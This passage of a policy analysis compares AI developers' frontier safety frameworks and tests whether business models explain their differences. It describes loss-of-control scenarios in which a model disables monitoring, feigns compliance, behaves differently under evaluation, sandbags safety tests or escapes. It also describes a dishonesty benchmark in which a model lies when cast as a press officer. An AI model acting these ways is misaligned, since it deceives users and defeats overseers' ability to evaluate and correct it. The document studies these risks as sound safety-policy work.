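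A model is at the high level if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta may then deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and no safeguard would work for the kind of release Meta plans. In that case, Meta may continue development only if the catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides on deployment.

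At both the high and critical risk levels, Meta promises tighter control over who can access a model's weights. Oddly, it limits this promise to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" only for critical models.

Meta publishes more numbers than most developers, and some are lenient. For biology, it gives an example based on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests for information that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model above the moderate level has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to three in five requests that use those tricks and still meet the standard. Meta says it may ask for more where the model or the setting is riskier. Even so, a model that only just passed seems likely to pose more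 than moderate risk.

#### Loss of control

Meta added loss of control to its framework in the April 2026 version. It treats this risk differently from weapons because it thinks the harm is too hard to foresee. Instead, it looks at two means of control that people could lose, which are the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. Meta assumes that if these fail permanently, catastrophe will eventually follow.

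People could lose the ability to evaluate models if AI development outruns Meta's testing or if models behave differently in tests than in use. People could also lose the ability to monitor a model if it disables the monitoring system or learns to look compliant. Automated AI research, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind list separately, therefore falls under loss of control at Meta.

The thresholds in the first round of tests are again fairly easy to reach. A model goes on to the second round if it can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, selectively change its performance on safety tests when prompted, or carry out a second, conflicting task alongside its main one. In the second round, Meta checks whether the model can do the research work of a senior Meta engineer, or whether AI progress has sped up substantially. It also checks whether the model can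 recognise evaluations and get past monitoring.

Meta suggests measuring the speed-up by how quickly models reach top scores on new benchmarks. Progress would count as substantially faster if models reached top scores on benchmarks in several fields within six months of publication, and did so for at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Outsiders could check this more easily than Anthropic's measure of effective computing power, but the result depends partly on how hard designers make the benchmarks.

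Meta's planned responses are less developed than its tests. They include better detection of suspicious behaviour, research on keeping models monitorable, and safety cases written before models reach the second-round abilities. Meta is still studying the risks of self-copying, escape from containment, the gradual erosion of human oversight, nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI-controlled machinery such as drone swarms.

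Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed its first Muse model in the three risk areas, including loss of control. Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use in its own assistant. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but Muse Spark is proprietary, as VentureBeat's *Goodbye, Llama?* reported. The framework still provides for open-weight releases.

### xAI and the use of benchmark scores

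xAI once tied its safety decisions to test scores more closely than almost any other developer; METR found a comparable emphasis only at Magic. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) used the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses. The draft gave 15% as an example of a threshold, next to an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. The figure was a placeholder, and xAI said it would settle on benchmarks and thresholds later.

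In August, xAI (2025) issued a fuller framework covering malicious use and loss of control. The cut-off that drew most criticism was for loss of control, where xAI would deploy only systems that were dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

According to LLM Stats' *MASK*, the test uses 1,000 questions to measure how often a model lies under pressure, which means knowingly stating something false and intending people to believe it. For example, a tester might ask a model whether a product has a known defect, and the model answers yes. The tester then tells it to act as the manufacturer's press officer and asks again. If the model now denies the defect, it has contradicted what it appears to believe. An honest mistake would not count, because the test compares the model's statements with its own beliefs rather than with the truth.

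A poor score is useful because people who supervise a model often have to rely on its reports about its own work, and those reports are less reliable if the model readily gives false answers. But the score is weak evidence of whether the model has dangerous aims. The model in the press officer example lies because someone told it to play a part, so it may be dishonest without pursuing its own ends. A model could also answer every question truthfully and still sabotage a project when nobody asks about it. A model that recognises the test could behave well until the test ends.

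The cut-off was also generous, since a model that lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions would pass. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That goes a bit far, because oversight depends heavily on honest reports, but the objection to using MASK as the main test is sound. The virology test is more closely connected to its threat model, because practical laboratory skill is one of the things a would-be attacker lacks.

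Meta also uses MASK, and its example threshold is a score of at least 40%, together with at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the MASK score is the share of questions on which the model doesn't lie, Meta would accept more lying than xAI did. However, Meta combines these scores with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, so they matter much less than the MASK score did for xAI.

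xAI's framework of December 2025 still promised quantitative thresholds. The June 2026 version names no benchmark and gives no numerical cut-off. xAI now covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It took the terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. xAI promises to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. It refers to "risk tiers" but doesn't publish them. Dropping a weak number may improve xAI's own decisions, but outsiders could at least have checked the old cut-off.

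xAI treats its four risk areas unevenly. For weapons, it describes refusals, filters and extra safeguards when a user's requests show that they intend to build one. For cyberattacks, it adds monitoring and training against known ways around its safeguards. It calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative", and looks for warning signs such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the hacking skills a model would need to escape. The framework lists manipulation as a risk but has no section on how xAI would address it.

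xAI encrypts its model weights, limits access to them by role and monitors for unauthorised transfers. It plans to document which attackers its defences should stop, including state-sponsored ones, but it doesn't give a RAND security level. It also tries to stop outsiders from collecting its models' written reasoning on a large scale to train competing models. xAI says this is meant to limit the spread of dangerous abilities, though it would also protect the company's investment.

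### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. METR's comparison, which used an earlier version of Microsoft's framework, lists only the first three. The current framework lists a wider range of risks than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

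Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. Only a model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment for these dangers, on the assumption that a model weak in all the general abilities cannot be dangerous in the tracked areas. The screening takes place during training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. It saves effort at a company that makes many small models, but it could miss a model trained narrowly in, say, virology. Microsoft says it wants to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests as those improve.

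The screening also applies when Microsoft adapts another company's model, if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. This rule would not seem to cover models that Microsoft only hosts for other developers or adapts lightly, which could leave out many of the models its cloud customers use.

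After the deeper assessment, Microsoft rates each tracked capability low, medium, high or critical. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards that lower it to medium or low before deployment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't find adequate safeguards.

Microsoft calls the security of frontier models "the first priority of this framework". It requires high-risk models to be protected against most cybercrime groups and insiders, roughly the attackers covered by RAND's SL3. For critical models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it admits that the necessary security practices are not yet mature. This emphasis fits Microsoft's position as the operator of the infrastructure its models run on, but testing whether a company's business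 explains what it stresses requires a comparison across all the developers.

Bias and discrimination come up only in Microsoft's guidance for customers. Microsoft reasons that these risks depend on how a model is used and on local law, so businesses that build the model into their products have to do some of the testing.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has a shorter list of risks. It sets "critical capability thresholds" in three areas, according to METR: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The list does not include misalignment or manipulation. When a model crosses a threshold, the development team has to apply appropriate safeguards. METR counts Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development. Amazon leaves other harms to its wider responsible AI programme, which covers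 eight areas.

The two cloud companies agree that a frontier framework should cover catastrophes and that ordinary harms should be handled elsewhere, but they disagree about whether the framework should plan for a model escaping human control.

### Discrimination, insecure code and the smaller frameworks

METR singles out NVIDIA and Cohere for stressing harms specific to a field of use as well as catastrophic ones. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. Under its framework, the risks that apply to a model depend on the model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. METR found no capability thresholds in the framework, but the framework does contain conditions for halting development.

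Cohere, which sells models to businesses, goes further in putting its customers' everyday risks ahead of catastrophic ones. Its framework divides risks into malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR's summary of Cohere's threat models does not include biological weapons, automated research or loss of control. A bank that uses an AI model to write software or screen job applicants is more likely to be harmed by insecure code, which can expose its customers' data, or by a discrimination lawsuit than by a bioweapon.

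By METR's count, Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment, though it does include security for model weights. Cohere can still address the harms it lists without thresholds, which suit dangers that don't exist yet. A company can test for discriminatory outputs every day, for example, without waiting for a model to reach a new level of ability.

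The framework from G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model crosses its biological threshold if it helps someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a weapon. The framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers misuse and loss of control but sets no capability thresholds. It is also the only one of the twelve frameworks without measures to secure model weights.

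Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, lists cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and possibly biological weapons as risks. It describes illustrative levels at which it would need strong safeguards, and it promises detailed tests before it deploys a frontier coding model. Even among these small companies, some plan for a model that acts on its own, while others don't mention the possibility.

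### Why guarding the weights loses its purpose after an open release

The security of model weights figures in eleven of the twelve frameworks METR compared, but it protects the public only while the weights remain private. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A company guards its weights so that nobody else can run the model outside its control. On its own servers, the company can screen requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. A thief's copy has none of these protections.
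2. An open-weight release gives everyone such a copy. An attacker who can download the model has no reason to steal it, so better locks on the company's own copy prevent no further misuse.
3. Only safeguards inside the weights, such as training to refuse certain requests, travel with the model, and users can undo those by training it further.
4. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year later, the company can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

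Security still matters before a model is published, though it doesn't help once the finished model is public. If someone stole the model during development, the company could no longer decide whether to release it. An intruder could also tamper with a model that many people are about to download. The company may also need to protect versions it never plans to publish, such as one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

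An open-weight developer therefore has to settle many questions before release that a closed developer can return to later. In particular, it needs to know what the model could do after a skilled attacker retrained it. When Meta tests a model for closed release, it assumes that attackers can only send requests to the model, using the best available techniques. For an open release, it also assumes that attackers can continue the training, and it trains the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do.

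The developer also has to allow for future tools. Meta tests its models with the tools and supporting software available at the time, but people will still have the published weights when better tools arrive. The developer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable without any monitoring, and whether to compare it with a world without AI or with the open models people already have. If the risk is too high, the developer can keep the model closed, offer it only to trusted users, or try to remove the dangerous ability.

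The model in the earlier example can break into well-defended systems without help. Under Meta's rules, the company might be able to offer it through its own products with filters, identity checks and monitoring. If Meta planned to publish the weights, those safeguards would be useless, and the model could count as critical because nothing else would reduce the risk.

### Chinese developers and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

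Open release matters especially in China, where several leading developers publish their weights. None of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, appears to have published a comparable framework. None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese developer, with publishing or updating fuller frameworks.

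The nearest equivalent is a framework written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), assessing each risk by where people deploy a model, where the threat comes from and which abilities make the harm possible. The seven risk areas include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February under the same title. The report covers a broader range of risks than most Western companies' frameworks, but it does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

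A developer can still take precautions without a framework. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot said it did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do. Removing the material affects every copy of the model, including those on other people's machines, where a filter on Moonshot's servers would have no effect.

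Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its gain over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Another may be that K3.1 Pro was built from K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

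Whether the release was cautious depends on which model it is compared with. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, so by the standard of marginal risk it added little to what hackers could already download. But it was a very large step up from K3. Attackers could also train the model on their own hacking material to try to restore what Moonshot had left out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

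The next table uses the same categories as the one for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with one company in each row. "Listed" means the company names the risk but sets no capability threshold. The last six rows are based on METR's December 2025 comparison.

| | Misuse: biological and chemical weapons | Misuse: cyberattacks | Misuse: manipulation | Autonomy: AI research | Autonomy: self-copying | Misalignment | Security of model weights |
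|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Required response | Required response, including for scams | Absent | Required response, under loss of control | Under study | Required response; safeguards still in development | Tighter access at high and critical |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk must be acceptable; no published cut-off | Risk must be acceptable; no published cut-off | Risk must be acceptable; no specific measures | Absent | Absent as a separate risk | Risk must be acceptable; no published cut-off | Encryption, access limits and monitoring; no RAND level |
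| Microsoft, February 2026 | Required response | Required response | Required response | Required response | Absent as a separate risk | Required response | Against most criminal groups and insiders at high; stricter at critical |
| Amazon | Required response | Required response | Absent | Required response | Absent | Absent | Included |
| NVIDIA | Listed | Listed | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Included |
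| Cohere | Absent | Malware listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Included |
| G42 | Required response, for biology | Required response | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Included |
| Naver | Listed | Absent as a separate risk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Listed, as loss of control | Absent |
| Magic | Required response, at an illustrative threshold | Required response, at an illustrative threshold | Absent | Required response, at an illustrative threshold | Required response, at an illustrative threshold | Absent | Included |

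## Do the differences follow from how each company makes money?

A company might write a safety framework that suits its business, on purpose or without noticing. It could stress risks that its products don't create, or word its rules so that it can keep selling a profitable capability. If this happens often, companies that earn money in similar ways should stress similar risks.

No published study appears to test whether the differences follow from how each company makes money. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It scores twelve frameworks, compares five frontier developers with the other seven, and suggests that the two groups may have different incentives. But it groups companies by whether they are at the frontier, not by how they make money. The Frontier Model Forum says, in general terms, that its members' approaches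 vary to suit "different development and deployment contexts". Any answer therefore has to be inferred from the frameworks and from what the companies sell. This can show that a rule suits a company's business, but not that the company wrote the rule for that reason.

### Five predictions that could fail

It is easy to find a commercial motive for almost any framework after reading it. If a company says a lot about a risk, it may be advertising its caution, and if it says little, it may be protecting its sales. A fair test needs predictions that could turn out wrong:

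- **Open weights.** Companies that publish their models' weights should say little about theft, since they give the weights away, and much about marginal risk, since that argument favours release.
- **Manipulation.** Companies that sell chatbots to the public should leave manipulation out, because a rule about changing people's beliefs could restrict their main product.
- **Customers' uses.** Sellers of chips, cloud access and business software should stress the harms that arise when customers put a model to work.
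- **Vetted buyers.** Companies that sell security tools should write rules on cyberattacks that still let them sell to customers they have checked.
- **Internal deployment.** Companies that rely heavily on AI in their own research should say more about the dangers of using models internally.

A prediction is met if the companies with the commercial trait clearly show the expected feature more often than the others do, and fails if they don't. The result is unclear if too few companies have the trait or if the texts fit either answer.

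### What each company sells

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of its income, because it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

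Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from an investment research firm, takes the figures up to September from the amended filing. Metered use, where customers pay for the amount of text a model reads and writes, brought in 79% of revenue, and subscriptions the other 21%. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over a year supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. PPC Land's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) notes that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement. The company sells mainly to businesses, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites spending data in which it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April.

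OpenAI depends more on consumers. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August 2026 and that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in its free and cheapest paid versions. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users that month. The table gives only the broad line of business for the other companies.

| Company | What it mainly sells | How it releases models |
|---|---|---|
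| Anthropic | Metered model use and subscriptions, mostly to businesses | Closed; Mythos 5.1 only through programmes for trusted users |
| OpenAI | Chatbot subscriptions and developer access, with some advertising | Mostly closed, some open weights |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which sells advertising, cloud services and subscriptions | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open |
| Meta | Advertising | Muse Spark closed, earlier Llama models open |
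| xAI | The Grok chatbot and developer access, alongside the social network X | Newer models closed, some older ones open |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and business software | Both closed and open |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud services | Nova models closed |
| NVIDIA | Chips | Many open weights |
| Cohere | Models for businesses | Closed for commercial use, some weights open to researchers |
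| G42 | AI and cloud services for businesses and governments | Some open weights |
| Naver | Search advertising and online shopping | Both closed and open |
| Magic | Coding models | Closed |

Several of these companies were making money from other businesses long before frontier models existed, so "how the company makes money" could refer to the whole corporate group or only to its AI products. Google DeepMind, for example, could count as the research arm of an advertising company or as a chatbot maker. Anyone who wanted to confirm the commercial explanation could choose whichever reading fitted better. Dividing the companies in advance by who mainly uses their AI helps avoid this. On that basis, five mainly serve the public (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Naver) and seven mainly serve businesses, developers and governments.

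### Open weights: unclear

Most of the companies that would test this prediction have no framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six organisations that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. All except Inflection have released the weights of important models. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework at Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

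Open release may therefore do more to explain whether a company writes a framework than what the framework contains. A company that releases a model openly can't recall it or monitor who uses it, so it can promise fewer safeguards. But several of these developers are Chinese, and Chinese law and politics could explain the gap just as well.

Meta's 2025 framework is the best test of the prediction among the twelve, because Meta was then publishing Llama's weights. It fits the half about marginal risk, since Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model that only matched existing tools would not reach the critical level. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also observed that Meta let its choice of safeguards depend on its release plans.

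The half of the explanation about theft fits the evidence badly. METR counted eleven companies with measures to secure weights, including Meta and NVIDIA, and NVIDIA publishes many of its models. Naver, the only company METR did not count, publishes some models, but so do several of the eleven.

Closed developers also appeal to marginal risk, which is a useful argument for any developer with a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum puts "heightened marginal risk" first among the four features that make a danger suitable for a framework, and all six of its members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had frameworks. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both allow comparisons with models that other companies have released, as earlier sections described.

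Closed developers also have a commercial reason to write about theft. The weights are what they sell, and a stolen copy could compete with them, as cheap open models already do. Axios quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A strict security chapter could reflect fear of a catastrophe, fear of lost sales, or both. A company that writes one may not spend much on security, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did worst on weight security among their earlier voluntary commitments.

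### Manipulation: failed

Google DeepMind and xAI, two of the five companies that mainly serve the public, include manipulation in their frameworks. So do Microsoft and NVIDIA, two of the other seven. The public-facing companies therefore list it slightly more often, contrary to the prediction that they would list it less often. Counting Anthropic as public-facing, because of its 40 million small customers, would make the rates equal at two in six.

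OpenAI runs the most popular chatbot and its framework does not list persuasion, which seems to fit a commercial explanation. But OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, before it began testing advertisements, and its published criteria suggest another reason for the removal, which is that the harm builds up slowly.

Google's example counts against the theory that advertising income leads companies to avoid the subject of manipulation. It runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses, yet Google DeepMind has a more developed manipulation threshold than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic, which has promised to keep its chatbot free of advertisements, has no manipulation threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta's entry for mass fraud, a danger on its own platforms, also counts against the theory.

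A weaker version of the prediction fits the frameworks better. Companies with chatbots might name manipulation as a risk as long as the rule doesn't restrict the product, which would fit Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold and xAI's lack of specific measures. Microsoft, which has a much smaller consumer chatbot, has a firmer rule, but one company is too few to support that argument.

### Customers' own uses: unclear

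Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks devote much space to harms in a customer's particular field, such as insecure code or discrimination. Both companies sell to businesses, which so far fits the commercial explanation. That explanation is very plausible for Cohere, whose list reflects the risks its customers face every day.

The other five business-facing companies don't follow the pattern. Microsoft and Amazon deal with discrimination elsewhere, and G42 and Magic list mostly catastrophic misuse and autonomy. The match could easily be luck, because seven of the twelve companies are business-facing and two picked at random would both come from that group about a third of the time (21 of 66 possible pairs).

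Of the five companies, Anthropic's framework is the hardest to explain by how the company makes money. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue that Sacra gives. Anthropic can lose that income by enforcing its rules, yet its framework leaves nearly all such misconduct to other policies and concentrates on new weapons, automated research and sabotage by AI models.

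Anthropic and Cohere have unusually similar businesses, since both train their own models and sell them mainly to companies. Yet their frameworks share almost no listed risks, and Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Something other than the type of customer must explain most of the difference, perhaps that Anthropic's models are much more capable.

### Cyber rules and vetted buyers: unclear

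Anthropic sells security tools. Sacra describes Claude Security, which searches a company's code for weaknesses and proposes repairs, and Mythos 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model as the widely sold Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards and goes only to trusted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. If the prediction were right, Anthropic should have written a cyber rule that permits such sales. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so it contains no such permission. A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that having no rule leaves Anthropic freest to sell. That may be right, but if a permissive rule and no rule both count as successes, the prediction can't fail.

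Google and Microsoft also sell security products, and both have cyber rules that could allow sales to vetted buyers. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general release, which leaves room for a smaller release. Microsoft has to lower the remaining risk to medium, and vetting customers could be one way to do that.

Meta's rule works in much the same way, though Meta is not known for selling security tools. Under almost any rule about remaining risk, a company can argue that careful buyers make a dangerous model safe enough. Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users appear in its protections against biological weapons, where they are useful to researchers and have no connection with selling security software. The wording of the cyber rules therefore doesn't show whether a company wants to sell hacking ability or just let defenders use it.

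### Internal deployment: met

The companies that most clearly use AI to build AI say more in their frameworks about internal use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for automated research and another for sabotage inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have rules for models' research ability and for some internal uses. Cohere, G42, NVIDIA and Naver, which are further from automating frontier research, have no entry for it in METR's comparison.

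Magic also fits, because it lists both automated research and self-copying. Amazon is a partial exception, since it has a threshold for automated research but doesn't list misalignment.

This result is weaker evidence for the commercial explanation than it seems. A company that uses powerful models for its own research is exposed to the danger whatever it earns from them, so an author concerned only with safety would write the same entries. The strictness of the rules is a better test. If the commercial explanation is right, a company for which research speed is worth a lot of money will discuss internal risks but avoid rules that slow its research.

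Some of the frameworks seem to fit a commercial explanation. Google DeepMind's research thresholds don't delay further development, and Anthropic's firmest commitment on misalignment is to report on it. OpenAI is the counterexample, since its rules require it to halt development at the Critical level for self-improvement. But it set that level at five times the 2024 rate of progress, so the halt would have little effect on its business until AI research had become very fast.

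### Four other explanations

If frameworks reflect what a company's founders and staff fear, its emphasis should stay much the same while its income changes, and two companies with similar customers should differ in emphasis when their founders' beliefs differ. Anthropic fits this explanation well. Its first framework, from September 2023, already treated autonomy as a danger in itself, when the company had few sales to protect. PPC Land puts its revenue that year, its first of commercial sales, at $41 million.

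Anthropic's legal form also allows beliefs to influence its framework. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force a change in the framework.

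At other companies, leaders' public views are a weaker guide to which risks the framework stresses. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, calls Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, an "AI accelerationist", yet the company has some of the most detailed tests for loss of control. Elon Musk has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade, but his company xAI has comparatively thin measures against loss of control.

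A company's beliefs are also hard to separate from its commercial interests. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose staff who joined for its safety mission if they felt it wasn't living up to its values. Losing scarce researchers would be expensive, so a framework that looks serious may save the company money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, found misalignment among the company's 18 summary business risks: its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A company could stress misalignment because it cares about humanity, because it fears liability, or for both reasons.

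The differences may follow from how close each company is to the frontier, if companies write rules for abilities their next models may have. Developers of the strongest models should then say the most about automated research and misalignment, whoever their customers are. Meta's case supports this, since it added loss of control in April 2026 and Forlini describes its models as having reached the frontier by October. The difference between Anthropic and Cohere also fits. Naver and Magic don't fit, because both listed forms of losing control or self-copying while well behind the leaders.

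Shared templates explain the frameworks' common core better than they explain the differences. METR publishes example drafts for companies to adapt, though it describes them as illustrative and not as recommendations. The Forum says its members agree on three areas (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour) and that each member covers at least two. If companies copy from the same templates, members should resemble one another despite having very different businesses, and they do. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all six members listed cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Five also listed automated AI research, which only one of the six non-members, Magic, did. An advertising company, a retailer and a seller of business software thus had much the same core list.

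Companies under the same law should converge on the risks it names, at least in the documents they write for regulators, though their voluntary policies could still differ. The Future of Life Institute describes a separate Anthropic compliance framework with tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents come from one company with one source of income, so income alone can't explain why their lists differ.

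### A test with only twelve companies

Statistical tests are little help in choosing between these explanations. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only three of the twelve to earn money in a particular way, and also the only three with a misalignment threshold, Fisher's exact test would give the probability of so close a match arising by chance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three companies with the trait. If three thresholds were assigned at random to different companies among the twelve, there would be (12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 220 possible sets of three companies. The probability of getting exactly these three is therefore 1 in 220, or about 0.5%.

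Coincidence would then be a poor explanation, but the test could not show which trait was responsible. The same three companies were also the first to publish frameworks, so testing early publication instead of income would also give 1 in 220. The calculation depends only on which companies are grouped, not why. Even a smaller probability would not separate the two traits. To do that, researchers would need companies that published early but earned their money differently, and others that published later but earned their money the same way.

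In December 2025, METR's actual table listed misalignment or loss of control for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, only one of which belongs to the imagined trio. Of the 220 possible sets of three companies, 136 include at least one member of that trio, so a match at least this good would happen by chance 62% of the time.

Using more recent frameworks changes the result, and so does changing the definition of covering misalignment. The next table counts how many of the same trio qualify. Entries for the smaller companies still come from METR's 2025 comparison.

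| What counts as covering misalignment | Companies that qualify | Members of the trio | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's table names it, December 2025 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI | 1 | 136 in 220 (62%) |
| A threshold that requires some step, 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | 2 | 52 in 220 (24%) |
| The same, plus OpenAI's rule for models with High hacking ability | The four above and OpenAI | 3 | 10 in 220 (4.5%) |
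| The same, plus companies that list the risk without a published threshold | The five above, xAI and Naver | 3 | 35 in 220 (16%) |

The decision to count one OpenAI clause lowers the result from 24% to 4.5%. Someone who wanted a finding below the customary 5% could count the clause and defend that choice well.

A commercial trait can also appear to explain the differences. All three companies that METR's table named in 2025 are among the five that mainly serve the public. Only 10 of the 220 possible sets of three fall entirely within those five, so the probability of this happening by chance is again 4.5%. But some traits will match by chance if enough are tried, and the commercial explanation did not predict this match. It also isn't obvious why serving the public would make a company worry more about misalignment.

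Membership of the Forum predicts automated research about as well. If the six entries for automated research were assigned to the twelve companies at random, at least five would go to the six members in 37 of 924 cases, or 4%. But the members include most of the largest developers, so this could reflect shared templates, size or closeness to the frontier. The test also assumes that companies decide independently, but they read one another's frameworks, hire one another's staff and sit on the same industry body, so the twelve documents provide less evidence than twelve separate decisions would.

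Following one company as its business changes would avoid some of these problems, since its founders and country usually stay the same. Meta is the obvious candidate because it moved from open models to a closed one. It published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, about building "more capable, personalized AI", the day after the date on its new framework. But its models were also catching up with the leaders and new laws were taking effect, which makes the effect of the business change hard to isolate. Anthropic offers a different comparison, because it kept its models closed and continued to sell mainly to businesses while its yearly revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. Successive versions of its framework are useful for testing whether commercial pressure loosens safety rules.

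## What companies added, dropped and loosened in their revisions

A company's founders, legal form and customers usually stay the same when it revises its framework, so the revision must have another cause, such as new evidence, a new product, a new law or a competitor's progress.

Commercial pressure would lead companies to loosen mostly the rules that their own next model might trigger, to do so shortly before a release, and to add only rules that burden them little. Learning would lead them to tighten some rules while loosening others, for reasons that make sense even for a company with nothing to sell. These explanations can be hard to tell apart, because a company often discovers that a rule is badly designed when a model gets close to triggering it.

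### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

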